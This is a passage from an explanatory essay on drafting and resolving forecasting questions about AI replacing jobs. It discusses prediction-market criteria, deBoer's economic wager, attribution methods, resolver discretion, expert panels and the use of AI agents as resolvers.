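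Ben West's *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiology is a poor guide to other jobs because the law protects radiologists unusually well. In a random sample of ten AI radiology products, West found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human labour. Some malpractice insurers exclude harm caused by AI. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore still have to pay for human work and could expect to be sued when the software made a mistake. West also thinks Hinton's remark was closer to an offhand hope than a considered economic forecast.

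Ten products is a small sample, so finding none that patients can use doesn't rule out that they could use as many as a quarter of all such products. A reader also objected that patients wouldn't buy scan readings themselves, and that a hospital would more realistically have technicians take the scans and send them to an AI company. West replied that the user's lack of a licence matters, not whether the user is a patient, and he doubted that a hospital would accept the malpractice risk. That answers most of the objection, although he wasn't certain how much the product authorisations would let a technician do.

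Another objection was that the law may forbid these products partly because they don't work well enough yet. West thinks medical authorisation depends on many things besides safety and effectiveness, and points out that Americans can buy cigarettes more freely than prescription glasses. He is probably right that a legal ban is a bad measure of quality, but it is still some evidence of quality, so a question writer can't ignore the law entirely.

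Another person replied that West was wrong to list bedside manner among the things people do better, because Claude had been more patient with her medical worries than any doctor. A programmer preferred human doctors because he finds human mistakes easier to spot. He added that few managers would want to swap ten subordinates for a chatbot, and that surprisingly few jobs are left once you remove physical work and work that law or custom reserves for people. If so, radiology is a better guide than West allows. This has to be checked for each profession. In the UK, only a registered auditor may sign a company's audit, but anyone may prepare a small company's accounts, so Whitlock has much less legal protection than a radiologist.

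The number of radiologists is also a bad measure of demand for them. As West notes, the supply is artificially limited, so lower demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number. Suppose hospitals want 1,000 radiologists but can find only 900. If AI then does the work of 80, hospitals want 920 but still employ 900, so a question about employment would show no change.

Hinton's remark combined a claim about reading scans with a claim about needing radiologists, and the employment record can't settle the first. It would be better to test the two claims with separate questions. For the first, an AI could read every scan at several hospitals before the radiologist does, with its reports kept sealed, and researchers could later compare both sets of reports with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. For the second, forecasters could predict when hospitals will send out AI reports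 that no radiologist has read.

### Three markets on replacement

Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* requires that by 1 January 2027 AI has fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a human. The systems must be on sale and deployed at scale, and no such job may need a person for any part of it. The market's probability was 6% in a copy from 12 July 2025.

As in Wildeford's market on ten-minute tasks, a single exception resolves this question as NO, so a false NO is almost guaranteed if AI takes over 99% of remote work. A false YES would need a very generous resolver, because proving a YES means checking every remote job. The exclusion for jobs that need "a legal person" is a good idea, but it removes only one of the obstacles to using AI. Whitlock's job needs a human because of an insurance policy, not a law, so a remote version would still count against AI. The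 criteria also exclude lawyers and doctors altogether, although the law reserves only some of their tasks.

Manifold's *First jobs to be replaced by AI?* sets a more moderate threshold for occupations from travel agents to judges, each with its own deadline. A job counts as replaced when at least 60% of filled US roles have their core duties performed "without direct human involvement". Roles in which AI only assists the worker don't count. The job descriptions come from O*NET or the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the proof must come from government data or at least two reputable industry-wide surveys.

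The word "filled" in the definition can produce a wrong NO, because a filled role has a person in it and a role that AI has taken over usually drops out of the count. Suppose there are 100,000 travel agents and AI replaces 80,000 of them. If the other 20,000 work as before, AI performs the core duties in none of the roles that are still filled, so the question would resolve NO under a literal reading. A later clause about functions being "automated/eliminated" suggests that the creator would resolve YES, but that clause could also produce a false YES if ordinary booking websites had eliminated the work.

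The evidence is also limited. BLS counts workers and O*NET describes what they do, but neither reports what share of the duties software performs without them. That leaves the two surveys, and managers may say yes too readily if asked whether AI "handles most of" a job. If no suitable survey exists, the option resolves as N/A. This is fairer than a default NO, but it means traders are partly betting on whether anyone will run such a survey.

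Manifold's *How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop* uses employment figures instead of surveys. It lists eleven groups of workers, including lawyers, software developers, drivers and chief executives, and compares employment in 2031 with what BLS had projected for that year. The market resolves to the fraction of groups that fall below 85% of the projection, although the criteria also refer to a count. In a copy from 16 December 2025, eight traders had it at 34%, or between three and four groups.

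To settle the question, the resolver needs the archived projections and the 2031 figures, and must decide why each group fell short. The creator promises to adjust for wars and other widespread shocks, and to drop a group if something specific, such as a ban on cars, explains its decline. Without those exceptions, a recession could produce a string of false YES results, but applying them takes judgment, so two honest resolvers could give different answers. A false NO is also possible, because employment of lawyers would stay level if AI did half of all legal work and cheaper advice brought in twice as many clients.

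BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency considers new technologies, including AI, when it makes its projections, so the baseline also reflects AI. If BLS expects AI to reduce a group from 100,000 workers to 80,000, the 85% threshold falls to 68,000. AI could then eliminate the expected 20,000 jobs without the group counting as a drop. This matters less for the older projections in the Manifold market than it would for a question written today.

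### Freddie deBoer's wager

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, $5,000 that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. He chose economic indicators because they are more or less objective, as Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him explaining, whereas people can keep moving the goalposts on a term like AGI. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the conditions. All 17 must be true on 14 February 2029, so deBoer loses if any one of these happens:

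| Indicator | DeBoer loses if it is |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | above 18% |
| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | below 68% |
| Jobs in any single BLS occupational category | down 50% or more |
| Real GDP, against February 2026 | down more than 30% or up more than 35% |
| Nonfarm labour productivity growth | above 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index, against February 2026 | down more than 60% or up more than 225% |
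| Average consumer price inflation | below −2% or above 18% a year |
| Median Fortune 500 profit margin | below 2% or above 35% |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value | above 65% |
| Employment in professional and business services | down more than 35% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers | down more than 45% |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations | down more than 60% |
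| Extra earnings of graduates over high-school leavers | below 30% |
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1 | 0.60 or higher |
| Top 1%'s share of income | 35% or higher |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | 30% or higher |
| Median household income relative to the mean | down more than 40% |

Alexander made a counter-offer of the same bet for 2036, saying that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. DeBoer doesn't appear to have taken it up. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) incorrectly calls Alexander's reply an acceptance.

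The thresholds look very wide, and several traders complained about them. DeBoer replied in a comment on Kling's newsletter that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to choose limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't breach. Vasco Grilo chose a much lower threshold in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025), a bet that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. An ordinary deep recession could decide that bet, so a low threshold risks a false YES. Raising the threshold reduces that risk but makes a false NO more likely, because AI would have to cause something worse than the pandemic did to reach it.

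Neither threshold could show whether AI had replaced accountants. Suppose the US has 1.5 million accountants in a labour force of 170 million. If they all lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point. DeBoer's combined clause is narrower, but if its five occupations employ 5 million people in total, losing all the accountants would lower that total by only 30%, well short of 45%. Economy-wide figures are easy to look up and suit a bet about whether AI transforms the economy, but they can't show that AI has replaced one profession.

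The clause on occupational categories in deBoer's bet could show substitution, but it is badly drafted. As written, deBoer could lose the whole bet because one small occupation lost half its jobs in an otherwise normal economy. Traders on Manifold asked whether "category" meant a major group or a detailed occupation. BLS uses 23 major groups and about 830 detailed occupations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance that at least one did would be 2% for the major groups and 56% for the detailed occupations. One trader thought interpreters and translators were already vulnerable. A reader on deBoer's site suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would mostly fix the problem.

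In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, where traders bet on each condition separately, that clause was the least likely to hold, at 71% in a copy from 19 April 2026. The others were between 78% and 92%. The 17 conditions are strongly linked, so traders on the combined market could reasonably put the chance of all of them holding at 61% in February 2026. If the conditions were independent, the chance would be only about 8%.

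DeBoer's settlement date is also a problem. He wanted to certify and pay the winner on 14 February 2029, according to a passage quoted on Alexander's blog, but official figures for household income and inequality in 2028 won't be out by then, and the employment figures may still be revised. *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession* describes a revision that removed 898,000 jobs from the US total for March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier estimate of the revisions had already lowered average job growth in 2024 from 168,000 a month to 106,000. A question with a threshold of 150,000 a month would have resolved YES on the first figures and NO on the revised ones, so the criteria should specify which release counts.

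### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which launched in April 2026, is the most thorough attempt to forecast employment by occupation. It draws on the *Labor Automation Tournament*, which has 93 questions on jobs, wages, hours, degrees and use of AI. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters must publish their reasoning. The Hub shows the median forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more. In October 2026, the typical question had 27 human forecasters, according to the Hub's statistics page.

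A typical question is how much the number of software developers will have changed by 2030 and 2035, compared with 2025. The resolver uses Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a yearly dataset from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). If BLS splits, merges or renames occupations, the resolver converts the new figures back to the 2025 classifications.

That last rule prevents some large errors. A trader on Manifold pointed out that BLS had once projected 23% growth in healthcare support jobs over ten years, and that the recorded growth was 88%. Much of the difference probably came from a new classification that moved personal care aides into the group. A resolver who compared the two totals would have counted those reclassified jobs as growth.

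OEWS is slow to reflect sudden changes in employment because each year's estimates pool about three years of survey responses. This is partly why BLS advises caution in using it for trends. If firms dismissed half of all accountants in one year, the published figure would take time to show the full fall.

The Hub forecasts 1% more jobs in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5% fewer in 2030 and 4% fewer in 2035. BLS projects growth of about 3% over the decade. Metaculus acknowledges that it can't attribute the whole difference to AI, but treats the BLS projection as a baseline for a world with little or no AI. Since BLS already allows for some effect of AI, that baseline is probably a little too low. The two forecasts may also make different assumptions about things like recessions and retirement.

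Metaculus separated the causes better by also asking forecasters what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, and if GDP kept growing. Comparing those answers with the main forecast gives a rough idea of how much of the expected job loss forecasters attribute to AI. The comparison is rough because if AI stops improving, the investment boom may also have collapsed, which would itself eliminate jobs.

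When Metaculus launched the Hub, it forecast that its "most vulnerable" occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035. These are the three occupations with the largest forecast declines, so the figure isn't evidence that anyone identified vulnerable jobs in advance.

Displacement may also be slow. The professional forecaster Patrick Molgaard notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though technology had already made their work nearly obsolete. A three-year question about a profession's jobs could therefore resolve NO while those jobs are still disappearing.

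### What "attributable to AI" means

*AI is not yet driving US job losses* (Semafor, 2026) reports that US employment figures showed no surge in job losses from AI as of September 2026, and cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had created a million American jobs. Young workers may be an exception. Stanford researchers, whose work includes *Canaries in the coal mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), argue that AI has already affected people early in their careers. But Metaculus notes that the Budget Lab at Yale had not seen strong signs of an effect.

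Both findings could be correct. The Yale research measures changes in the mix of occupations across the workforce, which a fall in employment confined to the youngest workers would barely affect. If these workers make up 8% of an occupation and their employment falls by 20%, that alone reduces the occupation's total employment by only 1.6%. A question with a 15% threshold for the whole occupation would miss this decline.

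A gap in employment between two groups doesn't measure how many jobs AI has taken, either. In an invented example, employment of accountants aged 22 to 25 falls by 12% over three years, while employment of people the same age in jobs with little exposure to AI falls by 5%. Employment of older accountants rises by 2%, and an official projection had employment of young accountants rising by 1%. Employers blame AI for a quarter of the posts they cut.

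| Method | Fall attributed to AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count the whole fall | 12 |
| Compare with young workers in less exposed jobs | 7 |
| Compare with older accountants | 14 |
| Compare with the official projection | 13 |
| Count only the cuts that employers blame on AI | 3 |

A question that requires a fall of at least 10 points "attributable to AI" resolves YES under three of these methods and NO under two.

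The comparison with other young workers is probably the best of the five, because it removes the effect of anything that hurts all young people equally, such as a weak market for graduates. But if young accountants who can't find work take jobs in cafés, they widen the gap twice, by lowering employment in accountancy and raising it in the less exposed group. High interest rates could also hurt accountancy and software more than cafés. Comparing young accountants with older ones in the same firms reduces some of these distortions, but if AI makes experienced accountants more valuable, the gap will include their gains.

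Employers' own explanations are the weakest evidence. A company may prefer to blame AI for redundancies caused by falling sales or overhiring, and Molgaard doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it so far.

"Exposed" also needs a definition. It usually means that AI could complete or assist with many of an occupation's tasks. BLS, which combined five outside sources into its own ranking, warns that exposure doesn't imply job loss. Another ranking may put bookkeepers in its top group but not accountants. Criteria that say "attributable to AI" should name the dataset, the exposure ranking, the comparison group and the calculation. A writer who can't do that would do better to drop the phrase and ask either how many people work in the occupation or how much of its work AI is doing.

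### Conditions short of job loss

Criteria for how much of the work AI is doing don't need to require job losses. A writer can instead set a minimum number of paying clients, a minimum share of cases that the system finishes without human correction, and a minimum period of use.

The share of work the system completes without human help is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose firms give a system 1,000 sets of accounts. It passes 300 difficult ones to a human and finishes 700, and reviewers correct 35 of those. The developer can truthfully report that 95% of finished accounts needed no correction, but these make up only 66.5% of the accounts the system received. The criteria should use all the accounts received as the denominator, or a system could meet them by passing the hard cases to humans.

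Uncorrected accounts may also be wrong. If reviewers were too busy to check carefully, the share of uncorrected accounts would overstate the AI's accuracy. For example, if an auditor found material errors in a tenth of the 665 uncorrected accounts, only about 600 of the 1,000 would be good. But if managers have to correct 15% of the accounts that human accountants prepare, it would be unfair to require the AI to get 99% right.

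For Whitlock's job, the condition might read:

> At least 20 UK accountancy firms, none of which is owned by the developer or has invested in it, must have paid for the same AI system for twelve consecutive months ending by 31 December 2029, but they need not have dismissed anyone. During those months, each firm must have given the system the year-end accounts of all its clients with fewer than 50 employees, or of a random half of them. Across all the firms, the system must have completed at least 85% of these accounts without a person doing part of the work or correcting a material error. Accounts that it passed to a human count as failures. A review or signature counts as a correction only if the reviewer made a material change. An independent auditor must check a random sample of 200 completed accounts and find material errors no more often than in 200 comparable accounts prepared by accountants.

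The sentence about signatures prevents a false NO at a firm where the law or an insurer requires a human to sign accounts that the AI prepared alone. Requiring twenty unrelated firms prevents a YES based only on the developer's own office or one unusually enthusiastic customer, but twenty is far too few to show that the profession has switched. To find out about the profession, a writer could instead ask what share of all small-company accounts AI prepares alone, if somebody publishes that figure.

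Twelve months covers a full cycle of year-ends, including the busy season. In a three-month pilot, the developer may have its best engineers on call, and the clients with the worst records may not come up. A second year would show whether firms renewed their contracts after seeing the system's mistakes, and renewal would be better evidence that they prefer it. But a second year would delay the answer, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The criteria should therefore allow routine updates to the same product.

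This condition still fails if every insurer forbids AI-prepared accounts. If that seems likely, the writer can ask for a parallel run, in which the AI and an accountant separately prepare accounts for every incoming client and the firm files only the accountant's version. This tests the AI on real, unselected work without needing the insurer's permission to rely on it. However, the firm loses nothing when the AI is wrong, and the builder may be annoyed at being asked for the same invoices twice.

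## Who should decide the unclear cases, and with how much discretion?

Some cases will be unclear however carefully a writer drafts a deployment condition. The one for Dana Whitlock's job counts a set of accounts as a failure if a person did part of the work. Suppose the AI notices that the builder's invoices are incomplete and writes out what to ask him, but the firm's receptionist makes the call because the builder hangs up on machines. On a strict reading, a person did part of the work, but most accountants would say the AI did it and the receptionist read out a script. If a fifth of clients need a call like this, the strict reading leaves the AI with at most 80% of the accounts, short of the 85% it needs, so the answer to the question depends on how somebody reads one phrase.

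Resolver discretion is the resolver's stated freedom to judge cases that the written criteria don't settle. Question writers disagree about how much to allow.

### Rules and judgment

The argument for discretion is that nobody can list every outcome in advance. The condition for Whitlock's job covers signatures and reviews but not receptionists, and a longer list would have missed something else. Following the text literally can also defeat the purpose of a question. For example, Polymarket's traders expected the question on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad to resolve No even after AI had reached the gold threshold.

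The argument for mechanical rules is that forecasters should predict events, not the resolver's judgment. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, Scott Alexander describes winning $250,000 on a bet about whether two years of new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, towards the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He admits that he was betting on human habits at least as much as on the origin of the virus. He reasoned that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after a controversial event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. This reasoning would have supported the bet equally well if the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

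Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract but still allows some judgment. Its administrators apply a reasonable interpretation of the text, and if a source becomes defunct or inadequate, they try to replace it with an equivalent one. If the outcome doesn't fit the text, they may annul the question. But for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus uses Resolution Councils, each made up of one or more named people with the authority to choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. This exception is sensible because annulling a question discards everyone's forecasts, and that loss is greatest on the questions people care about most.

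### How the resolver changes the forecast

A simple formula shows how much the resolver can affect a forecast. Let p be the chance that the event happens. Let a be the false-NO rate, the chance that the resolver says NO if the event happens, and b the false-YES rate, the chance that the resolver says YES if it doesn't. Leaving annulment aside:

P(YES) = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of replacing accountants like Whitlock by the deadline. She expects the resolver to miss a real replacement 25% of the time and to declare a false one 10% of the time. The chance of a YES resolution is then 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 16.5%. More than half of that, 9 percentage points, comes from false YES resolutions. The false-YES rate matters more here than the higher false-NO rate because it applies in the 90% of cases where AI hasn't replaced the accountants.

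Here is the same 10% belief about AI with four invented resolvers:

| Resolver | False-NO rate | False-YES rate | Chance of YES | Share of that from false YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 25% | 10% | 16.5% | 55% |
| A literal reader of strict criteria | 40% | 2% | 7.8% | 23% |
| An AI enthusiast | 5% | 20% | 27.5% | 65% |
| A careful judge with good criteria | 10% | 3% | 11.7% | 23% |

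With the first resolver, a sensible forecast stays between 10% and 75%, however certain the forecaster is about AI. The two kinds of error cancel out when p is about 29%. P(YES) overstates the chance of the event when p is lower than that and understates it when p is higher. A reader who knows both error rates can calculate p as (P(YES) − b) / (1 − a − b), but forecasters rarely publish the rates they assume.

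The error rates are also higher when the case is close. If AI clearly can't prepare accounts in 2029, no reasonable resolver will say YES. Suppose the 90% chance that AI doesn't replace accountants is made up of a 60% chance of clear failure and a 30% chance of a near miss. If the resolver wrongly says YES in 30% of near misses and never in clear failures, these errors still add 9 percentage points to the chance of a YES resolution. Question writers should therefore spend most of their effort on near misses like the receptionist's phone call.

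### Leaving it to one person

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, created the Manifold market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* It resolves YES if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that somebody has built a system roughly matching the worker in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or at least similarly capable. The system can be for internal use only. Mowshowitz will accept Aschenbrenner's word on whether this happened, or use his own judgment if Aschenbrenner doesn't say.

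Aschenbrenner knows best what he meant, but a trader pointed out that, having made the prediction, he has a modest incentive to confirm it. The trader asked YES holders how much their forecasts would change if Mowshowitz alone judged the market. One said his would fall from about 60% to about 50%. The market stood at 61% in a copy from December 2024. This is only one holder's rough estimate, but ten points is a large difference for the choice of judge to make.

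The rule also makes a YES more likely because people tend to announce when their predictions come true, and seldom when they don't. Mowshowitz can still resolve the market YES if Aschenbrenner stays silent, so a YES can happen in two ways. A writer who wants the predictor's help could let him rule out a YES but not declare one, because his admission that his prediction had failed would be much better evidence than his claim that it had succeeded.

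Other traders asked what the criteria meant. One wondered whether the market was about a general-purpose worker or a software engineer, which he thought would be much easier to build. Another asked whether a demonstration would be enough, whether companies had to be able to rent the AI as a service, or whether it had to replace half of all knowledge workers. A third answered part of that question by quoting the clause about internal use. Mowshowitz could have prevented much of the confusion by adding two or three sentences to the criteria.

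Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, will resolve his own Manifold market, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025), according to what he believes on 17 July 2028. He won't trade in it. The AI tools must be publicly available and able to produce high-quality original research with very little human input. When a trader asked whether proving theorems would be enough, Litt replied that the market also covers making definitions and conjectures.

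Litt linked to a more precisely worded market on a related question but said it had some minor problems as a proxy. His own judgment avoids those problems, and as a working mathematician he will probably notice whether the tools are doing research as good as his. But he works mostly on algebraic geometry and number theory, so he will have to rely partly on colleagues for other fields. The market's description also contains two standards, because the question is whether AI has an "absolute advantage" over human mathematicians in all areas, but outperforming most professional mathematicians is enough. A system could be better than Litt at everything he does and still be worse than the best fifty people in his field. Traders put the chance of a YES at 30% in August 2025, before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

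Manifold's *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* is resolved by its creator, who works at the software company ZeroPath. The market is about the first model to score at least 75 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The creator will judge whether ZeroPath could save time and money by using that model to replace one of its engineers, or to do the same work with fewer people. His example tasks include fixing a reported error and moving a cache from one cloud provider to another. He promised not to bet.

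After trading had begun, the market's creator defined "fewer people" as 60% of the team, a 40% reduction, because ordinary developer tools might shrink a team slightly. A trader objected that this was a much higher bar than the original wording and that 20 people had already bet. The trader had asked the AI model Claude for a neutral reading, which suggested a reduction of 10–15%. The creator gave in and chose 80% of the team, a 20% reduction. The trader was right about the timing, but he had also placed an order for YES shares, so a lower bar was in his interest.

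An 80% bar matches "replace one of our engineers" only if the team has five engineers. In a team of ten, replacing one leaves 90% of the engineers. Another trader later complained that the market had changed from employing an AI as an engineer to saving one engineer's worth of work. He argued that the car would meet that standard, since driving to work saves a team of eight people at least eight hours a day compared with walking or taking the bus. The creator says he will very likely resolve the market YES, though not yet. In a copy from May 2026, the market's probability of YES was 81%.

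The ZeroPath market shows that discretion is most dangerous when the resolver uses it to change a question's meaning after people have forecast. The creator's direct knowledge is still valuable, because he can see whether his company needs fewer engineers, which no public dataset would show. But outsiders can't check his answer, and one small company is weak evidence about the profession.

A resolver who can't decide between YES and NO can sometimes resolve to a probability instead. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the market's creator promised that if nobody ran a suitable test, he would resolve to his own probability that an existing AI could out-forecast the community. If he chose 70%, each YES share would pay 70% of its full value. In a close case, this is fairer than giving everything to one side, and it preserves more information than annulling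 the market. However, traders then have to predict the number that one person will choose.

### Asking a panel

If a panel decides the unclear cases, the answer depends less on one person's opinions. If each of five members is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if they all believe the same misleading press release, the panel does no better than a single member.

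In 2019 Parallel, which had published the *AI Forecasting Dictionary*, introduced an AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, describe it as a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI whose judgments would allow people to forecast a wider range of questions. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 AI could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level by playing against itself. If nobody had tried to build such a program, the Council could judge whether a competent team would have succeeded. The plan was for at least five members from different organisations to meet about once a quarter and decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons.

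The Council doesn't seem to have lasted. Parallel wanted to add the Council's verdicts to the Dictionary to guide later cases, but the Dictionary also seems to have stalled. This may be partly because questions about AI often take five or ten years to resolve, and it is hard to keep volunteers interested for that long.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a newer panel of AI experts, called LEAP. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the AGI question depends on whether a majority of LEAP's members agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

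The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming that would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Nobody is likely to measure the 90th-percentile worker in hundreds of occupations, so without the panel the question would never be resolved. But the panel's members will have to vote largely on impressions, and sceptics may take years to change their minds, so a majority could agree well after such a system first existed. The question runs to 2100, when few of today's members will still be on the panel, so the answer may depend on whom the Institute recruits.

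Panel members' forecasts about their own panel are also easy to misreport. The Institute originally reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* notes, it later corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who gives rapid progress only a 15% chance could still expect that share, if she thinks 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 13% will if it doesn't (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23). A forecast of a majority vote, unlike an expected share, is a probability, but it is still a probability of what the panel will say.

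### A panel with a contract at stake

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have a panel decide whether AGI had arrived, and the answer would have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to define AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

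That figure doesn't measure whether AI can substitute for a professional, although it looks objective. A popular chatbot with advertising could earn $100 billion without replacing any accountants. Someone would also have had to judge whether a system could generate the profits before it had done so.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft from a false YES by OpenAI, which had an interest in declaring AGI, but it didn't prevent a false NO, because the panel could act only if OpenAI made a declaration. A panel for a forecasting question should be able to open a case itself, or at least accept one from any forecaster.

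The plan appears to have been abandoned. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and the announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and The Verge both conclude the clause is gone. A forecasting question that relied on the panel's verdict would now need another resolver.

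### Letting AI decide

AI can apply the same instructions to thousands of questions cheaply. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them a few months later. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which a fourth agent running on Opus 4.5 then decided.

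A single expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes per question. The AI had made four errors. It had resolved one question YES instead of NO and another NO instead of YES, and it had failed to annul two others. Bosse and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, the company that built the system, estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

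If about 29 of the 100 questions should have resolved YES, as in the full set, the false-NO rate was about 3% and the false-YES rate about 1.5%. Those rates would turn a 10% chance of an event into an 11% chance of a YES, a very small distortion. But each rate is based on a single mistake, and the questions were mostly about regulation, markets, diplomacy, courts and other current affairs. One was whether the Haas team would score at least 55 points in a Formula 1 season. The rates may not apply to deciding whether a receptionist did part of an accountant's work, which is a different kind of problem.

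The missed annulments are more worrying for questions about AI and jobs. The expert thought 3 of the 100 questions should be annulled, and the AI had annulled only one of them. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, but the AI annulled five. Without the tiebreaker, the Gemini agents would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

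The agents also struggled to search databases, extract figures from long PDFs and confirm that something hadn't happened when nobody would have reported it if it had. They could have the same trouble checking whether 20 accountancy firms have used an AI system for a full year. An agent that finds nothing online may resolve the question NO even if the firms are using the system without publicizing it. Newer models may search better, but they can't find records that nobody has published.

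Using several agents helps less when they make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the Gemini agent that had a different prompt on about 100. An AI panel should therefore use different models and prompts, and a person should review the cases where the agents disagree.

Ajeya Cotra used two models in this way, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, when she scored her predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. When their answers about the birthday party differed, she leaned towards Sol's answer that AI probably hadn't organised one, but called the result unclear. Fable's first answer on another prediction was that AI had produced a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, but when she asked the models for their best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking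 for specific examples exposed the error and is a good routine check on any AI resolver.

The two models can also agree too readily. Both rated Cotra's standard for making a simple visual novel game as probably met, because Steam had games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had done more for those games than write one paragraph, but she thought AI could probably meet the standard with a good harness. She also decided that AI had beaten her prediction about a mathematics paper "in spirit". That decision made her forecast look worse, since she had thought the outcome unlikely, but traders in a market could fairly have complained that the prediction called for a paper.

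Metaculus forecasters expect AI to take over some of this work. In November 2025, they put the chance that AI will resolve the site's own YES/NO questions at 71% by 2030 and 87% by 2035 (Metaculus, 2023).

### Safeguards

Resolvers shouldn't trade on the questions they resolve. Litt and the ZeroPath creator promised not to, as did Wildeford in his market on ten-minute tasks. The promise should also cover private bets. Even then, a promise not to trade doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since Aschenbrenner could own no shares and still want to be right. Resolvers should therefore disclose their public predictions on the subject and any financial tie to a company whose system might qualify. For the same reason, an AI model shouldn't be the only judge of whether its developer's system can replace accountants.

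The resolver should also publish reasons for the decision, citing the evidence and the clause that decided the case and answering the best objection to the ruling. Parallel's Council didn't plan to require reasons, so later members couldn't have known which facts had mattered and would have found its verdicts hard to reuse.

Traders need time to respond to a draft ruling before it becomes final. Wildeford allowed 48 hours, which suited his market, but people would need at least two weeks to examine an audit of 200 sets of accounts. The resolver should judge the comments by their arguments rather than their number, because many commenters will have money on the result. Votes by token holders have the same problem.

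It's better to deal with unclear wording long before then. Metaculus administrators are most willing to clarify a question that has recently opened, or to add detail that doesn't substantially change its meaning. If nobody raised a problem while the question was open, they demand stronger evidence from anyone who complains later, which gives forecasters a reason to speak up early. Metaculus would probably have rejected the ZeroPath creator's 60% rule, because people had already bet on wording that suggested a much lower bar.

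Precedents make discretion more predictable. The writer can publish a few invented cases with rulings when the question opens:

> The accounts count as the AI's work if a receptionist reads the AI's questions to a client, but not if the receptionist works out which invoices are missing. They still count if a partner corrects the spelling in a note, but not if she corrects the tax due by a material amount.

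The writer can also test a resolver with invented cases. Suppose the writer invents ten cases that should resolve YES and ten that should resolve NO, and the resolver gets two of the YES cases and one of the NO cases wrong. That suggests a false-NO rate of 20% and a false-YES rate of 10%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the writer may have chosen unusually hard ones, but the writer can use each disagreement to find a phrase to fix before anyone forecasts.

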